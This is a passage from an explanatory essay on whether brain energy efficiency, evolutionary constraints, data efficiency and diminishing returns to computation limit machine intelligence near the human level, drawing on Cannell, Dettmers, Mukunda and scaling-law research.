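A synapse also does more than flip a bit. Cannell treats it as multiplying a signal by the strength of the connection, using a flow of charged particles. If the average number of particles is N, the number varies randomly by about √N. Distinguishing 256 levels of signal (8 bits of precision) requires √N to be at least 256, so N must be about 65,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, each multiplication takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, some 350,000 times Landauer's minimum. All the synapses together would then use between 0.1 and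 1 watt.

The brain's wiring also uses energy. Cannell's figures imply about a million kilometres of it, carrying around ten bits a second. If moving a bit one nanometre takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the wiring needs about 1 watt. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the efficiency limit for a computer of its size.

The forum user DaemonicSigil replies in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the laws of physics don't require any of this extra energy. A machine can recover most of the energy in a bit's barrier when it erases the bit, however reliable the bit was. It can also multiply digitally. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases at most 16 bits, which takes a minimum of about 0.32 eV, a twenty-thousandth of Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space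 carries its data any distance without using any.

Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which, like brains, turn the energy of each bit into heat. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical at room temperature, and hardly anyone is working on them. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, his claim is about engineering. The brain may be close to the limit for ordinary switches and wires, but a new kind of wire could raise that limit.

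In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed physicists, who mostly doubted that the brain was near Landauer's limit. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely, and suggested that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert made a similar point about the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send one bit along an axon, the fibre that carries its signals (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). Michael Frank, whose work Cannell cites, was less sure. He thought that some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible, and that nobody knows enough to say (*A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020*, 2020).

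Even if we knew exactly how much energy each operation in the brain takes, we wouldn't know how well the brain uses its operations. In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. A phone uses a few watts, less than a brain. The brain is therefore far from the best possible performance per joule at chess.

### What evolution was selecting for

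The argument from evolution is that natural selection would have made people more intelligent if that were possible. A contributor to *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* suggests that intelligence might level off at an IQ of 210, just above the human range. Nobody has ruled this out, but the evidence about what limits brains suggests that evolution stopped where it did for other reasons.

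The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy. Cannell notes that it is three times as large as expected for a primate of our build. Laughlin (2014), in *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?*, argues that neurons must use energy efficiently and that many of the constraints on them are inescapable.

Birth is another constraint, because a newborn's head is already a tight fit in its mother's pelvis. Biologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply does more to limit the brain's growth before birth, but either one would make a larger brain a greater burden.

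Larger brains also have slower internal communication. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second and cross ten centimetres of brain in a millisecond, but many thin ones are a hundred times slower. Thicker axons are faster but take up room and push neurons further apart. Thinner axons would save room, but Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may already be at or close to the physical limit on how thin they can be. In a very thin axon, a single channel that opens by chance can set off a false signal.

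A brain with twice as many neurons would also need four times as many connections to keep each neuron connected to the same share of the others. Otherwise each neuron would connect to a smaller share, which would make it harder to combine information from distant parts of the brain.

Larger brains need more food and make birth more dangerous, but these drawbacks are a poor argument for a general limit on intelligence. Natural selection stops enlarging a brain when the added benefit no longer outweighs them, even though a slightly larger brain would still be useful. Machines aren't constrained by childbirth, so engineers with plentiful electricity can continue past that point.

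Signal delays are different because they reduce the benefit itself, and machines have them too. But electrical signals in cables travel at roughly half the speed of light, about a million times as fast as signals in the fastest axons. An electrical signal can cross a kilometre of cable in about seven microseconds, much less time than a signal in an axon takes to cross a brain, although switches along the way add delays.

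Evolution also selected for surviving offspring, not for skill at proving theorems. A commenter in the same discussion replied that human intelligence evolved when it was "far from the most important priority". People anatomically like us have existed for well over 100,000 years but invented writing only about 5,000 years ago. A species can begin to build a civilisation as soon as it is intelligent enough, so the first one to do so is unlikely to be near the maximum possible intelligence.

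Machines also have advantages that evolution could not give to brains. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned, move it to faster hardware, and let many copies share what each learns. A surgeon with 20 years of training can't copy that skill to another person.

Biological constraints may help people form abstractions. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people take in and communicate so little information that they have to form compact, abstract models of the world. A machine that can absorb vast amounts of data might never need such models, and so never develop them. Genewein and colleagues think that training on human data gives machines some human abstractions, but they leave open whether this is enough. AlphaZero is evidence against a strong version of the argument because, without having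 to communicate with anyone, it formed chess concepts that grandmasters could learn.

### How people learn from so little

By the age of 13, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which is more than 200,000 times as much language. Leading American laboratories don't publish this figure for their latest models.

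The difference in energy is smaller but still large. A 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. Meta reported that training the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million chip-hours, on chips that draw up to 700 watts. At full power, that is about 22 million kilowatt-hours, enough to run about 6,000 brains for 20 years. The brain figure leaves out the rest of the body, and the Llama figure leaves out cooling and failed experiments.

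Counting only words may understate how much data people need. The optic nerves carry roughly ten million bits a second, so a 13-year-old has probably received at least as much raw data as Qwen3's training text contains. But most of what the eyes receive is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak. Evolution also gives people a head start, though what they inherit has to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes. So people probably do learn much more from each sentence than current models do. This would fit Chollet's idea that human learning is close to an optimum, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that current training methods are poor.

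Sceptics can fairly use the comparison to argue that today's methods are wasteful, and that developers may run out of text or electricity before their models match people at everything. If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats the same facts as evidence that more efficient methods are possible, since people have general intelligence, learn from little data and run on about 100 watts, including the body. It argues that if laboratories run short of data, this will delay them only until they invent methods that need less.

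The human example shows that better methods are possible, but it doesn't show when anyone will find them, or that they will work on ordinary chips. Energy efficiency, at least, has been improving quickly. According to the same site, leading AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If both trends held, the energy needed for a fixed level of performance would fall by a factor of

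1.4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 4

each year. That doesn't mean that the need for data has fallen as quickly. Reinforcement learning can be especially slow to teach a model anything, because each pass-or-fail result carries so little information.

Copying also changes the comparison, because developers can train a model once and copy it, while schools have to teach every child separately. If a company runs a million copies of a model that took 22 million kilowatt-hours to train, the training energy comes to 22 kilowatt-hours per copy, less than a brain uses in two months.

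### Why a less efficient machine can still do more

A brain runs on about 20 watts, while developers can give a machine as much power as they can pay for and deliver. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, then the largest operating AI data centre, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, enough to run about 47 million brains. *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026) gives a figure of 1,246 megawatts on 6 December, enough for about 62 million brains.

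Counting operations gives a lower total. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By Cannell's estimate for the brain, the data centre performs as many operations as 1.5 million to 15 million brains, although it is 4 to 40 times less efficient per watt.

This comparison depends on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows. Some people think that reproducing it would take more than 10²² operations a second, which is several times what Colossus 2 can perform. By Landauer's bound, the brain's 20 watts could not power that many operations if each erased at least one bit. Such bounds rule out only the most extreme estimates. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, considered them a helpful reply to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes,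 but in notes published by Open Philanthropy he also compared them to estimating the number of fraudulent votes in a US election from the world's population.

Intelligence also doesn't increase in any simple way with the number of operations. Forty-seven million people don't think 47 million times as well as one person, and a badly designed program can waste any amount of computing power. The comparison shows only that the brain's efficiency doesn't prevent a machine from using far more computation than a person.

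The same distinction applies to speed. Cannell argues that neurons are slow because this saves energy. A computer as efficient as the brain might use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. Slow thinking with a large memory may be the best use of 10 watts, but a data centre has enough power for a faster design. The fastest version would still be hard to build, because it would become hotter than the surface of the sun if packed into the volume of a brain, and spreading it out would lengthen its wires.

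Cannell argued against the idea that an AI could become vastly more capable within hours or days by rewriting its own code on the same hardware. If he is right about the brain's efficiency, progress will require more hardware and take longer. When another commenter attributed to him the view that people are near the limit of intelligence, he replied, "I certainly don't believe that".

### Diminishing returns

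More power helps only while extra computation still improves performance. The best remaining argument for a limit near human level is that each increase in computation improves performance less than the last.

In 2020 Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error at predicting text falls as a power of the computation C used to train it, roughly

error ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by about 11%, and halving the error would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Such a curve never becomes flat, but each further improvement takes far more computation than the last.

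A small reduction in error can still make a large practical difference. If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it can complete about 10 steps with a 90% chance of making no mistakes. If its accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, it can complete about 105 steps with the same chance. This may partly explain why METR's measure of task length has kept doubling.

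A related claim is that ability grows with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of ability. This would make an explosion in ability unlikely, but ability would still rise by a constant amount each year if computation kept multiplying at a constant rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computation can achieve. Together, these increase "effective compute" about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold.

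If ability depends on the logarithm, losing one source of growth also slows progress much less than one might expect, which is less helpful to sceptics.

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Progress, compared with the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25 times | 100% |
| Investment and algorithms | 7.5 times | 83% |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 62% |
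| Algorithms alone | 3 times | 45% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms. Growth of this kind must also end at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such curves into an S shape, but they say nobody knows when. The logarithmic claim does not imply that this will happen at human level.

Equal steps in ability can also be large. If each tenfold increase in computation added 200 Elo points, two such increases would raise a program's expected score against the world champion from 50% to 91%.

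Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks hardware will stop improving much sooner. *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) reproduces his complaint that people discuss superintelligence as if it were a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical". According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), his main concern is moving data between a chip's memory and its processor. Halving the size of a chip's features makes room for four times as many transistors but only about twice as many wires at its edge, so each transistor gets less data.

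By Cannell's figures, reading the connection strengths of a brain-sized network from a graphics chip's memory would take about 3,000 joules for each step of the network's activity. At 100 steps a second, that is 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the power of a brain, which stores its connections where it uses them. Data centres reduce the energy needed per task by using each strength for many tasks at once. Cannell also judged that the chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical energy limits. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach those limits by about 2028 if the factor was 10, and by about 2035 if it was 100.

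Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the AI cloud company Together AI, replies that developers waste most of the capacity they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Full use would make training up to five times as fast and running models more than ten times as fast. But chips often stand idle waiting for data, so Fu's gains require progress on the same problem that worries Dettmers. Fu also points out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so their performance didn't yet reflect the newest chips.

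If individual chips stop improving, companies can still buy more of them. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s. Colossus 2's estimated power then grew by about a third between September and early December. This growth can't continue for ever, because money and electricity are limited. But it means that even if Dettmers's argument is correct, progress would become slower and more expensive, with no particular reason to stop at the level of the best humans.

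In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) argues that the more people know, the harder it becomes to learn more. He quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who recalled that in the early days of quantum mechanics it was easy for second-rate physicists to do first-rate work. He also cites research by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

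The chip example also shows that adding researchers can overcome diminishing returns, since chips kept improving. The industry took decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year, so the same money would buy 18 times as much AI work after about two years. This would help only with research that AI can do.

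Mukunda's stronger point is that something other than thinking often limits progress. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while 80% paid for the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Intelligence can't shorten that wait, though he acknowledges that it can improve the choice of experiments. If one in ten drugs succeeds in trials and better selection raises that to one in five, the same number of trials produces twice as many treatments.

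For some questions, better selection may not help either. Mukunda cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who observed that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might also have to wait for the next accelerator, though it might learn more from existing data than people have.
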